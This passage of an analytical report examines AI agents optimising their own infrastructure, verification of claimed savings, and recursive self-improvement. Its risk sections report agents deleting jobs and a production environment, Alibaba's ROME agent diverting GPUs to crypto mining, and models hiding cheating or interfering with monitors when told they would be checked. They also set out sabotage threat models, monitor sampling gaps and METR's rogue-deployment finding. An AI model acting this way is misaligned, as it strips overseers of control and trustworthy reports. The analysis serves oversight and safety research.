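| Cost falls by 20%, price stays the same | $4 | $10 | 60% |
| Cost and price both fall by 20% | $4 | $8 | 50% |
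| Cost stays the same, price falls by 20% | $5 | $8 | 37.5% |

A customer who pays $8 cannot tell whether the developer's costs have fallen or it has accepted a lower profit.

OpenAI's announcement links the 20% saving to GPT‑5.6 Sol, while the price cuts in Constellation Research's headline are for GPT‑5.6 Luna and Terra. OpenAI may use the same improvements for all three, but a lower price for Luna is weak evidence about the cost of serving Sol.

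Prices are more informative over a long period. A company that profits from a product for years must have costs below its price, so a large and lasting price cut sets an upper limit on those costs. It doesn't show how far costs fell, because outsiders don't know where they started.

Audited accounts would help outsiders narrow the range of plausible savings. If a company's serving costs rose from $10 billion to $14 billion while the number of tokens it served rose by 75%, its cost per token fell by 20%. To calculate this, a reader would need to know the number of tokens and which costs the company counts as serving costs.

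The accounts would still not show why the cost per token fell. Friar writes that OpenAI directs work to whichever supplier offers the best performance for the money, and that having a choice of suppliers helps it keep prices under control. A better contract for renting GPUs would lower the cost per token just as a faster kernel would. Auditors check that a company has recorded its costs correctly, and have no reason to estimate what those costs would have been without an agent.

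### Why energy data cannot reveal a 0.7% gain

Google publishes its electricity use every year, but a gain of 0.7% is too small to see in those figures. According to the company's 2025 environmental report, its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. At that rate, consumption grows by 0.7% in about 11 days.

Suppose the new scheduling function had lowered Google's electricity use by 0.7% for the whole of 2024. Without it, electricity use would have grown by about 27.9% instead of 27%. No outsider could have predicted the growth accurately enough to notice the difference, because growth depends on how many people use Google's products, which new data centres open and what chips they contain.

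In practice the effect on electricity use would probably be even smaller, because Google may have used the recovered capacity for other jobs. The benefit would then be extra computing work or a delay in buying new machines, neither of which can be measured with an electricity meter.

A larger saving at a single site would be easier to detect. If an agent cut the energy used to cool one building by 30%, its power usage effectiveness could visibly improve within weeks. If the company published monthly figures for each site, outsiders could then check whether the timing matched its claim, though they would still have to allow for the weather and for changes to the equipment.

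### Whether current rules cover savings

In November 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed an annual energy survey of data centres, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). It would cover every data centre in the country designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment, and the agency expects about 1,400 responses a year. The proposal does not say whether data centres would have to respond.

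The EIA would collect figures on energy use and related features of each site, but publish only totals. A company that used 20 terawatt-hours a year in the United States and saved 0.7% of it would save 0.14 terawatt-hours, less than 0.1% of the 176 terawatt-hours that all US data centres used in 2023. EIA staff would see the figures for each site, but would have no estimate of how much energy it would have used without the agent. The agency allows less than nine hours for each response, which is too little for a proper study of savings.

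The European Union requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, water use, reused waste heat and installed computing capacity each year. These figures can show whether a building has become more efficient, but not how much useful work its computers do. The public sees mainly national and EU totals.

Many large companies also have outside accountants check the environmental figures they publish. The usual standard is limited assurance, in which the accountants look for signs of serious errors without testing every number. They could check a saving too, if the company published it with those figures and explained how it had estimated what the data centre would have used without the agent. The protocol that engineers use for buildings would be a sensible starting point.

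Other recent commitments concern safety. In September 2026, six companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press describes it as a voluntary promise by the companies to police themselves. Anthropic also pledged that month to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

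| Rule or commitment | Subject | Status | Does it test savings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US survey of data centres | Energy | Proposed | No |
| EU data-centre reporting | Energy, water, heat and computing capacity | In force | No |
| Assurance of environmental reports | The figures a company reports | Required for some companies, voluntary for others | Only if the company includes them |
| White House accord | Control of AI systems | Voluntary | Not in the terms reported |
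| Embedded evaluators | AI safety | Pledged by Anthropic and OpenAI | Not in the pledges reported |

Embedded evaluators could still see some of the evidence needed to verify the savings. To find out whether GPT‑5.6 Sol had cheated on its kernel tests, an evaluator would have to look at the code, the tests and the model's record of its work, and an outsider would need the same material to verify the kernels' speed. But the evaluator could conclude that the model had behaved honestly without calculating what OpenAI saved.

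According to Friar, OpenAI has agreed to a public, independent audit each year of its commitments at Project Camellia, a data centre in Georgia. Those commitments include paying for its own energy and infrastructure and conserving water. The audit does not cover the cost of serving models, but OpenAI could publish a similar audit of its reported savings.

### What a verifiable claim would disclose

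A company could make a saving much easier to verify by publishing the following:

- what the percentage is a percentage of, for example all processor cores in the fleet or the cost of serving one model
- the baseline, with its date and the version of the software
- the period and the share of machines or traffic covered
- how the company estimated the counterfactual, and the range of uncertainty
- other changes made during the same period
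- the results of quality tests before and after
- the cost of the search, and what people contributed to it
- who checked the figures, who paid them and what data they could see.

The evidence for a reported saving would fit into a paragraph. To give an invented example, a company might report that it ran a new scheduling function on a random half of 40 clusters for eight weeks, and that stranded processor cores fell from 6.0% to 5.3% of all cores, with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points for the reduction. Google gave most of this kind of information for its virtual-machine scheduler, but has not done so for AlphaEvolve's function.

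Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret. A fast kernel is a trade secret because a rival with the same chips could copy it. Detailed traffic records would reveal how many customers a company has, when they are active and how much spare capacity there is. Suppliers could use the cost figures when they negotiate prices.

Publishing the code could also create security risks. An attacker who knew exactly how a scheduler chooses machines might design jobs that land on the same machine as a victim's, then try to steal the victim's data. Published serving code could help attackers find requests that use an unusual amount of computing power. Records of jobs and requests may also contain customers' data, which a company has no right to publish.

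These reasons apply mainly to code and raw data. A company can state its baseline, the measurement period and the range of uncertainty without helping attackers, and Google has already published its scheduling function, which is arguably more sensitive than any of them. Cost figures are harder to disclose safely, since a rival can learn something from even a percentage by combining it with public prices.

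If the data is confidential, a company could hire an auditor to examine it and publish only a conclusion. The auditor would have to do more than read the company's own report. The auditor could, for example, choose some clusters at random, have engineers switch them back to the old software for a few weeks, and take measurements with separately checked instruments.

Running old software on part of a fleet sacrifices some computing capacity, but only a modest amount when the change is small. If the new function saves 0.7%, switching it off on a tenth of the machines for four weeks would sacrifice about 0.005% of a year's capacity.

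## What can go wrong when a model changes the systems it runs on

The access an agent needs to find savings also lets it do damage. An agent can make a mistake that spreads to thousands of machines, worsen a model's answers or safety checks without anyone noticing, use the computers for another purpose, or deliberately sabotage the systems it works on. Companies have reported mistakes and a case of diverted computing power. Evidence for deliberate sabotage comes mostly from experiments, but developers take the possibility seriously enough to assess it.

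### Mistakes that reach many machines

A bug in a scheduler, a compiler or a shared kernel can affect everything that depends on it, whereas a bug in one application mainly affects that application's users. Small improvements to these shared systems are valuable for the same reason. A 0.7% gain in capacity is equivalent to 61 extra hours of computing a year, so a 13-hour failure of the whole fleet would cancel about a fifth of the year's gain.

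In December 2025, a service at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, failed after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that relies on four people familiar with the outage. Amazon published a reply disputing the newspaper's explanation.

| | Financial Times | Amazon |
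|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| What failed | A customer-facing system for managing costs | One service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions |
| Cause | Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error: a misconfigured role |
| Approval | No second person had to approve the change | The engineer had broader permissions than expected |
| Other incidents | A second outage involved another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer | No second event affected AWS |

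The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The agent decided to delete the environment, and the misconfigured role allowed it to. Amazon says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The permissions would have allowed that, but an engineer repairing a live service would probably not have started by deleting it.

Amazon told reporters that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no error rates. An agent that makes mistakes at the same rate as an engineer but makes ten times as many changes will make ten times as many mistakes. After the outage, Amazon began requiring peer review for access to production systems, which is a sensible precaution whichever account is right.

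Neither account suggests that Kiro was trying to save computing power. An incident at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, more closely resembles an efficiency agent's work because it happened on a computing cluster. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started several helper agents, which ran without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs.

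Anthropic's monitoring did not cover these agents. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's 186-page report, Anthropic found out about the deletions only because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

### Worse answers and missing safety checks

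Slightly worse answers from a model are harder to notice than a deleted job. A language model computes a score for every possible next token. If two scores are close, a faster kernel that rounds differently can change which one is higher, and the rest of the answer may then change too. Most of these differences are harmless, but a kernel or setting can also make answers slightly worse on average, or much worse for a rare type of request.

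Small declines are hard to measure. Suppose a model answers 90% of test questions correctly, and a new configuration lowers this to 89.5%. If engineers test each version on its own random set of $n$ questions, the typical random error in the difference is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{n}}$$

On a service that answers a billion requests a day, a decline of 0.5 percentage points in accuracy would mean five million more wrong answers daily. A test with 1,000 questions per version could miss that decline, because the sampling error in the comparison is 1.3 points. Reducing the error to 0.25 points would take about 29,000 questions per version. Using the same questions for both versions would help, but a short test could still miss the change.

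Agents sometimes trade quality for speed, as Qwen3.8‑Max did on one training task in RSIBench-Infra. Google, OpenAI and Meta do not describe this happening in production in their accounts of the savings. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company would not report a decline in quality that it had not noticed.

Safety checks also use computing power. Many services run classifiers, which are models that look for dangerous requests or answers. If classifiers use 3% of a service's GPU time, an agent could save most of that by checking fewer requests, and a test of speed and answer quality would show the gain but not the lost protection. Meta's standard ways of reducing the resources used for logging include recording only a sample of events, but sampling could make a security log useless. These risks are hypothetical, and none of the developers' accounts describes an efficiency agent removing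 a safety check.

However, a safety check can be off for a long time without the company noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case from the same risk report, in which Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons blocked nothing from May 2025 to April 2026 in conversations between its models and about 50,000 contractors who gave feedback on them.

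A configuration setting had disabled the check, not an agent trying to save money. According to rud.is, the setting also switched off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so reviewers had no warning that anything was missing. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no evidence of concerning misuse. But the service had worked normally for eleven months without the check, and an agent that removed one to save computing power could be just as hard to notice.

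### Computing power used for another purpose

An agent that can run code on a company's machines can also run code that has nothing to do with its task. The clearest reported case comes from Alibaba, which used reinforcement learning to train an agent model called ROME to do tasks with software tools. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, says that the agent diverted some GPUs to mining cryptocurrency.

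The first warning came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which had detected suspicious network traffic from the training servers. The training measurements had not revealed the problem. The team initially suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. When the alerts recurred over several training runs, the team compared the alert times with its own records and found that they coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The team then found in the model's logs that the agent had started these actions itself.

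No prompt had asked for mining, and the tasks did not require it. The report describes the behaviour as a side effect of letting a model use tools freely under reinforcement learning, but does not establish why the model chose mining. The model may have been searching for a valuable use for the machines, or imitating something in its training data.

The evidence that the agent was responsible is fairly strong. The firewall's records match the model's logs, although both belong to Alibaba, and the company had little reason to invent such an embarrassing story. Alibaba does not say how many GPUs the agent used or for how long, so the cost could have been trivial or substantial.

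Cryptocurrency mining could also distort an efficiency figure. Mining keeps GPUs busy, so the measured share of time they are in use would rise, while the amount of training per GPU-hour would fall. A developer that rewarded an agent for keeping its chips busy could therefore mistake wasted computing power for a saving.

Alibaba responded by creating training examples with hidden security problems. In one type, something in a coding task steers the agent towards changing protected system files, and the matching example shows how to finish the task safely. This training may make the behaviour rarer, but the firewall alerts were useful because they did not depend on the agent behaving well.

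### Deliberate sabotage

A model commits sabotage if it intentionally works against its developer, for instance by hiding a flaw in code it writes. Anthropic has published several assessments of this risk. In its April 2026 update on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic warns that models writing large amounts of critical code for powerful organisations might use this access to influence decisions, or to insert and exploit security flaws.

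The August 2026 report lists eight ways in which this could lead to a catastrophe, according to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary that quotes the report at length. Four of them directly concern the machines and software on which models run:

- hiding weaknesses in code that a future model could exploit
- corrupting the data used to train future models
- copying the model to outside machines and operating there
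- running agents inside the company without its knowledge.

The others are two forms of interference with safety research, along with interference in other AI developers' research and in government decisions.

Anthropic's assessment of the overall risk has risen during 2026:

| Date | Models assessed | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
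| April | Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August | Models in use by mid-July, including an unreleased one called Model 2 | "Low" |

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it used Opus 4.6 heavily for coding but did not believe the model had dangerous, consistent goals of its own. Its *Risk Report* (2026) from that month based this view partly on experience with earlier models and on tests before release. In August, the company raised its risk rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that year that agents in their tests had attacked real systems outside the company. Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported a "very low" rating, but it chose the higher one because it had become less certain.

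To sabotage a company repeatedly without getting caught, a model would have to plan without writing its plans down, disguise its actions and choose the right moments to act. Anthropic's tests suggest that its models are bad at all three. The company also argues that a model with harmful aims in many situations would probably have revealed them during training or testing. It is less confident about a model that has such aims only in particular situations, but expects monitoring to catch at least one step towards a catastrophe.

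The argument depends heavily on the tests and the monitoring. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, as thezvi points out. Anthropic's monitors also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The company found that this reasoning had accidentally influenced rewards in an estimated 5.1% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks could learn to write harmless-looking reasoning, which would make monitoring less effective.

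The ratings cover only intentional behaviour that could contribute to a catastrophe, so they exclude honest mistakes and careless code. If the helper agent on Anthropic's cluster deleted the jobs by accident, the ratings don't cover what it did. "Low" is not a numerical probability, and thezvi would lean towards "medium" on the same evidence.

In some experiments, current models have behaved deceptively. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which leading models covertly changed code while working as agents. In another experiment, Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores. When the researchers told the model they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide what it had done or interfere with the monitor. The researchers designed these situations to provoke or study bad behaviour, so the results do not show how often it happens in ordinary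 work.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an outside assessment by METR, which measured GPT‑5.6 Sol's time horizon. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk from agents that these companies use internally. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how the companies used them.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that the agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, in which a group of agents runs autonomously without people's knowledge. The conclusion does not mean that they started one. It is also compatible with Anthropic's low rating, because a small group of unauthorised agents might do little harm. The assessment ended in mid-March, more than four months before OpenAI described GPT‑5.6 Sol's work on its own serving software.

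### Why infrastructure differs from other code

An agent with broad access to infrastructure may be able to change the logs that record its actions, the tests that score its work, or the limits on how much computing power it can use, whereas an agent that writes a web page usually cannot change how engineers judge the page. Such changes can cause problems even if the agent has no bad intention. If it deletes old logs to save storage, for example, it may also delete the only evidence of an earlier mistake.

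The systems that supervise a model may also depend on the software the model changes. A faulty kernel that makes one language model less accurate can do the same to another that runs on the kernel and looks for suspicious behaviour. The fault may also affect the agent that engineers would normally ask to find it.

Supervision by similar models is another common weakness, because models with similar training may overlook the same problems. Anthropic uses Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 to monitor other Claude models, and Opus 4.8 to review proposed code changes. The Next Web reports that Anthropic also asked Claude Mythos 5 to review the August risk report. The model's review raised concerns, so it was useful, but it was not independent.

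Heavily optimised code is difficult for people to review. Unlike Google's one-line scheduling formula, a fast kernel may process one block of data while it fetches the next, so a reviewer has to understand the chip's timing as well as the mathematics. An unusual line might be a clever optimisation, a mistake or a deliberate weakness, and the reviewer may have no quick way to tell which.

Tests can partly replace an understanding of the code. A new kernel that gives the right answer on millions of inputs is unlikely to contain an ordinary mistake, but a deliberate flaw could affect only one rare input that the tests never include. Google's experts addressed this problem for their FlashAttention kernel by confirming that it was correct for all possible inputs, which is much harder than running a test.

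### Safeguards and what they protect against

No single safeguard covers all four risks, and some safeguards work only if another is already in place. For example, monitoring the agent's activity is of little use if the agent has permission to delete the records.

| Safeguard | Most useful against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Readable code | Mistakes and hidden changes | The fastest code is often the hardest to read |
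| Human approval | Destructive or surprising actions | With many changes to review, people may approve some they do not understand |
| Separate permissions | Deletions, diverted computing power and altered logs | An agent may inherit all the permissions of the engineer who starts it |
| Protected evaluators | Faster code that lowers quality or exploits the test | They protect only what they measure |
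| Staged release | Mistakes that show up quickly | A slow decline or a hidden flaw can pass every stage |
| Activity monitoring | Misuse and sabotage | It may see only part of the activity, or find the damage afterwards |

The usefulness of monitoring depends on its coverage, which varies widely at Anthropic. According to the August report, one monitor checks all model output that includes reasoning from the most common agent software. Another, which also receives the prompts, checks a quarter of the potentially important actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools.

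If an agent takes ten suspicious actions and the monitor selects each one independently at a rate of 25%, the chance that it checks at least one is 94%. At a rate of 0.2%, the chance is 2%, and the agent would have to take 1,000 such actions for that chance to reach 86%. rud.is reports that the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

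A suspicious action can still be missed after the monitor selects it. A second stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the real problems. Researchers then read about 50 records a week. A METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in this system and found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

Anthropic has also expanded its monitoring since the period the report covers. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August 2026, Anthropic says it now monitors most other internal use of agents based on its leading models. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Both changes address problems that contributed to the deleted jobs.

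### Narrow searches and agents with broad access

For a narrow search such as AlphaEvolve's work on Borg, the available safeguards are probably enough. The language model only proposes edits to a marked piece of code, and engineers decide whether to deploy the result. A bad scheduling function could waste capacity but could not alter a model's answers, and sabotage would be hard to hide in a formula with four short terms.

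This protection comes more from the design of the task than from the model's good behaviour. AlphaEvolve exploited a flaw in a processor simulator, but this produced a misleading score that engineers could investigate before anyone built a chip. Testing the programs it proposes means running them, so even a narrow search needs an isolated machine.

OpenAI's description of GPT‑5.6 Sol suggests the model had broader access, because it also started training runs and intervened when hardware failed. A fixed evaluator that can check a kernel cannot check every action an agent might take while repairing a training run. OpenAI says people led the process, which should reduce the risk, but it does not say whether the model could change the monitoring.

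Broad access can quickly become normal. In Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now "routine". Anthropic separates the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do:

$$\text{expected damage} = \text{probability of failure} \times \text{damage per failure}$$

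According to Anthropic, better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but giving models broader access keeps increasing the damage a failure could do. If failures become half as likely but each does ten times as much damage, the expected damage is five times as high. Anthropic considers the productivity gains worth the risk as long as it can make the products safe.

A developer can still give an agent useful work without full control, as NVIDIA's read-only access and Salesforce's fixed processor limits show. Anthropic took a similar precaution when it introduced Model 2, starting with limited use in parts of the company with better controls. These restrictions slow some work, and developers will be more tempted to relax them as agents become more reliable.

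The safeguards are as hard for outsiders to verify as the savings. After its incidents, Anthropic told US congressman Greg Casar that the safeguards on its public products "would have prevented the behavior". Casar's office objected in a follow-up letter that nobody outside the company can evaluate that claim while Anthropic withholds the logs.

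## Whether these savings speed up AI development itself

A developer that gets more computing from the same machines can use it to build its next model, which may then find further savings. This loop is a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems. It works only if the developer puts the freed capacity into research and the next model is better at finding savings.

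Savings in serving can help research in two ways. First, they can free machines. If a fleet is split equally between serving customers and research, and serving then needs 20% fewer machines, a tenth of the fleet is freed and research can have 20% more machines than before. Second, the developer can run more research agents for the same money. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its main internal platform in August 2026. If each agent cost 20% less, the same budget would pay for 37,500. But if customer demand absorbs the freed capacity, which OpenAI's shortage of computing power makes likely, research gains only later, when the extra revenue pays for more chips.

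Freed research chips get used quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the number of GPUs assigned to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% over the following week, and other models were assigned about 85% of the freed GPUs.

### When the loop fades and when it grows

Let $g$ be the proportional gain from the first round, and suppose each later round yields $r$ times the gain of the round before. If $r$ is below 1, the total is finite however many rounds follow:

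$$g + gr + gr^2 + gr^3 + \dots = \frac{g}{1-r}$$

With a first gain of 1% and $r = 0.5$, the rounds yield 1%, 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and so on, and the total approaches 2%, twice the first gain. The table shows how strongly the total depends on $r$. It adds the gains together, which slightly understates the totals because successive gains multiply.

| $r$ | Gain in round 10 | Total after 10 rounds | Total after endless rounds |
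|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 0.39% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% | No limit |
| 1.1 | 2.4% | 15.9% | No limit |

In practice $r$ would change from round to round, falling as engineers and agents use up the easy savings and rising if each new model is much better at research than the last.

The series also counts rounds without including how long each one takes. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. He shows that capability can grow to infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. An agent may tune a kernel in days, but a trip around the loop ends only when the developer has trained the next model, and a 1% saving in training time shortens a 100-day run by just one day. Ord expects any period of faster-than-exponential growth to end when developers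 can no longer shorten the generation time.

### The savings next to a year of ordinary progress

AI developers were improving efficiency quickly before agents did any of this work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast the computation needed to train a model of a given capability has been falling. Two of the estimates are for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. One is an improvement of 3 times a year, and the other, for the largest models, is 2.5 times a year. Two estimates for the whole training process are 3.5 and 10 times a year.

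If efficiency triples every year, an improvement the size of OpenAI's, 1.25 times the output for the same money, takes

$$12 \times \frac{\ln 1.25}{\ln 3} \approx 2.4 \text{ months}$$

The same calculation puts the other reported savings in scale:

| Reported saving | Output from the same resources | Equivalent at 3 times a year | At 6 times a year | At 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: 0.7% of capacity recovered | 1.007 times | 2.3 days | 1.4 days | 1.1 days |
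| Google: Gemini training time down 1% | 1.01 times | 3.3 days | 2.0 days | 1.6 days |
| OpenAI: serving costs down 20% | 1.25 times | 2.4 months | 1.5 months | 1.2 months |

This comparison is only about size. The yearly rates describe training, while OpenAI's saving is in serving, and lowering the cost of serving a model does not by itself make the next model better.

Some of these savings are also limited. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels that run at 50% of their maximum efficiency, which can improve only by a factor of two. If ordinary progress is threefold a year, perfecting these kernels would equal less than eight months of it, and a developer could make that gain only once.

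### Anthropic's test on training code

Models have improved very quickly at this kind of optimisation in tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment that the company repeats with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

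In May 2025, Claude Opus 4's code ran on average about 3 times as fast as the original. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's ran about 52 times as fast.

Anthropic warns in a footnote against reading this as a real-world training speedup, because the gain depends on how much the starting code can be improved. Engineers have already tuned the code that trains a commercial model, and a large training run also spends time moving data between thousands of chips. On the more realistic systems in RSIBench-Infra, the best agents typically gained about a third. Anthropic does not say how much time Claude has saved in training its actual models.

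The comparison between models is more informative than the comparison with people, since both models faced the same task. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup, but a researcher with another week might get much further. The test therefore shows that models have rapidly improved at the skill behind infrastructure savings, but it does not show how much they could save in production.

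### How fast the developers say they are moving

In September 2026, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 that its internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in AI development. Anthropic also reported that the model is far from being able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers.

In Anthropic's survey of 130 research staff in March 2026, the typical respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was lower. Even if the reported figure was right, Amdahl's law limits the effect on the company as a whole. AI would have to make two thirds of all the work four times as fast to halve the total time ($\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{2}$). Waiting for experiments, deciding what to try next and reviewing code could easily take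 more than the remaining third. Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

Anthropic also uses an R&D Automation Index to measure how much of its research is done by AI. On this index, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. According to Mint, "leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that AI systems may be rating work that AI produced.

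OpenAI reports several measures of activity:

- By mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked.
- The typical researcher used more than $600 of computing a day through agents, at the prices customers pay.
- The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since records began in January 2025.

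An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a one-hour job still counts as a full agent-workday. OpenAI adds that its computing capacity has grown a lot since 2025, which may explain some of the extra experiments. It believes agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but it expects overall progress to lag behind these measures and does not quantify the acceleration.

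Agents also use some of the capacity they help to save. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. In their model, this happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

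$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effect of capability on research} \times \text{effect of efficiency on capability} > 1$$

The product plays the same role as $r$ in the series. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first quantity at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In the data, a 1% gain in efficiency goes with an increase of about 0.065 points on this index, which makes the third quantity 6.5.

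The second quantity is the hardest to measure. It has to be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, for the product to exceed 1, so each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

To estimate $r$, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no measurable boost at the start of that period and a fourfold boost by the end, the figure from Anthropic's survey. Each point then corresponds to an increase of about 9%, because sixteen successive increases of 9% multiply to about 4. That gives an $r$ of just under 0.6, so an initial gain of 1% would eventually grow to about 2.4%.

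The true value is probably lower, because the survey answers are likely to be too high and people's work is only one input to research. According to one estimate in the paper, researchers' salaries are around a third of the cost of training a model. If their work contributes a third of research effort, $r$ falls to about 0.2, and the 1% gain becomes only about 1.25%.

However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. If, for illustration, the boost had risen from twofold to fourfold over the last four of the 16 points, each of those points would have raised it by 19%, which is above the 15% threshold. An average below the threshold is therefore weak evidence about the newest models.

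Suppose people keep producing new gains at a steady rate, and each one leads to a series of further gains, each $r$ times the size of the one before. The loop then eventually multiplies the pace by $1/(1-r)$, so a doubling would need an $r$ of 0.5. Anthropic did not find a sustained doubling, which roughly suggests that $r$ is below 0.5 or that the later rounds have not had time to arrive.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that better models earn more money, which pays for more chips. It also assumes that better algorithms work equally well at every scale, although some appear to help mainly in very large training runs. In a note that METR (2026) published in July, two of the paper's authors call the estimates "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

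### Self-improvement or ordinary engineering

The savings can reasonably be called an early form of self-improvement. GPT‑5.6 Sol rewrote software that it runs on, and AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models, shortened Gemini's training. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, and they give inference optimisation as an example. If self-improvement is beginning, infrastructure is one of the first places it should appear.

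The size of the first savings also matters less if each new model finds more. Anthropic argues that AI advances mostly by making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, rather than through brilliant new ideas, and that Claude is now good at much of that work. Once agents can write the code, computing power may limit research, so saving it would ease a shortage that could otherwise stop AI from speeding up its own development.

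One argument that these savings are ordinary engineering is that efficiency was already tripling every year without these agents. An agent that removes waste from a kernel also leaves less for the next agent to find. Suppose training has two parts that each require 50 units of resources, and AI can improve only one of them. Each doubling of that part's efficiency saves half as much as the one before, so the total falls from 100 to 75, then to 62.5 and 56.25, but never below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst of progress a growth spurt, and expect it to stall unless AI also starts to improve the other part.

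Other industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, have similarly needed more and more research effort to keep progress steady, because the remaining ideas are harder to find.

The second interpretation fits the evidence better for infrastructure savings alone, because the reported gains are worth days or weeks of normal progress and there is a limit to how fast kernels can get. The first interpretation becomes more convincing if the same models also speed up work with more room to improve, such as designing new training methods. This has only partly happened. OpenAI says its researchers now use agents for every category of research work, but high-level planning still makes up a minimal fraction of what the agents write.

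### Acceleration as a safety threshold

Developers also measure acceleration for safety reasons, because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix problems in each new model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework it uses to assess dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 5 was close to substituting for its researchers and whether AI had dramatically accelerated the company's work, and concluded that the model did not cross the threshold.

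For Opus 5.5, Anthropic compared its pace of AI development with a sustained, AI-attributable doubling, which excludes short bursts and progress that comes from hiring people or buying chips. An infrastructure saving alone is unlikely to double the pace. Even if a 20% cost cut applied to all of a developer's research computing, and computing were the only limit on research, the pace would rise by only 25%.

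Establishing whether AI has doubled the pace of AI development is as hard as verifying a saving, because both require estimating what would have happened without the AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading developers have been growing two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. That growth alone could speed up progress considerably. The developer has the records needed to separate the effect of AI from the effects of more staff and chips, and it also chooses the method.

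Anthropic may, however, have an incentive to understate how much AI speeds up its research. A company that advertises its agents benefits from reporting a large saving, but reporting a large acceleration could oblige it to add safeguards or slow down. Anthropic has not necessarily understated its pace, and it did publish the 26% figure, which drew attention to how much of its research AI now leads. Still, readers have reason to want an outside check on low figures as well as high ones.

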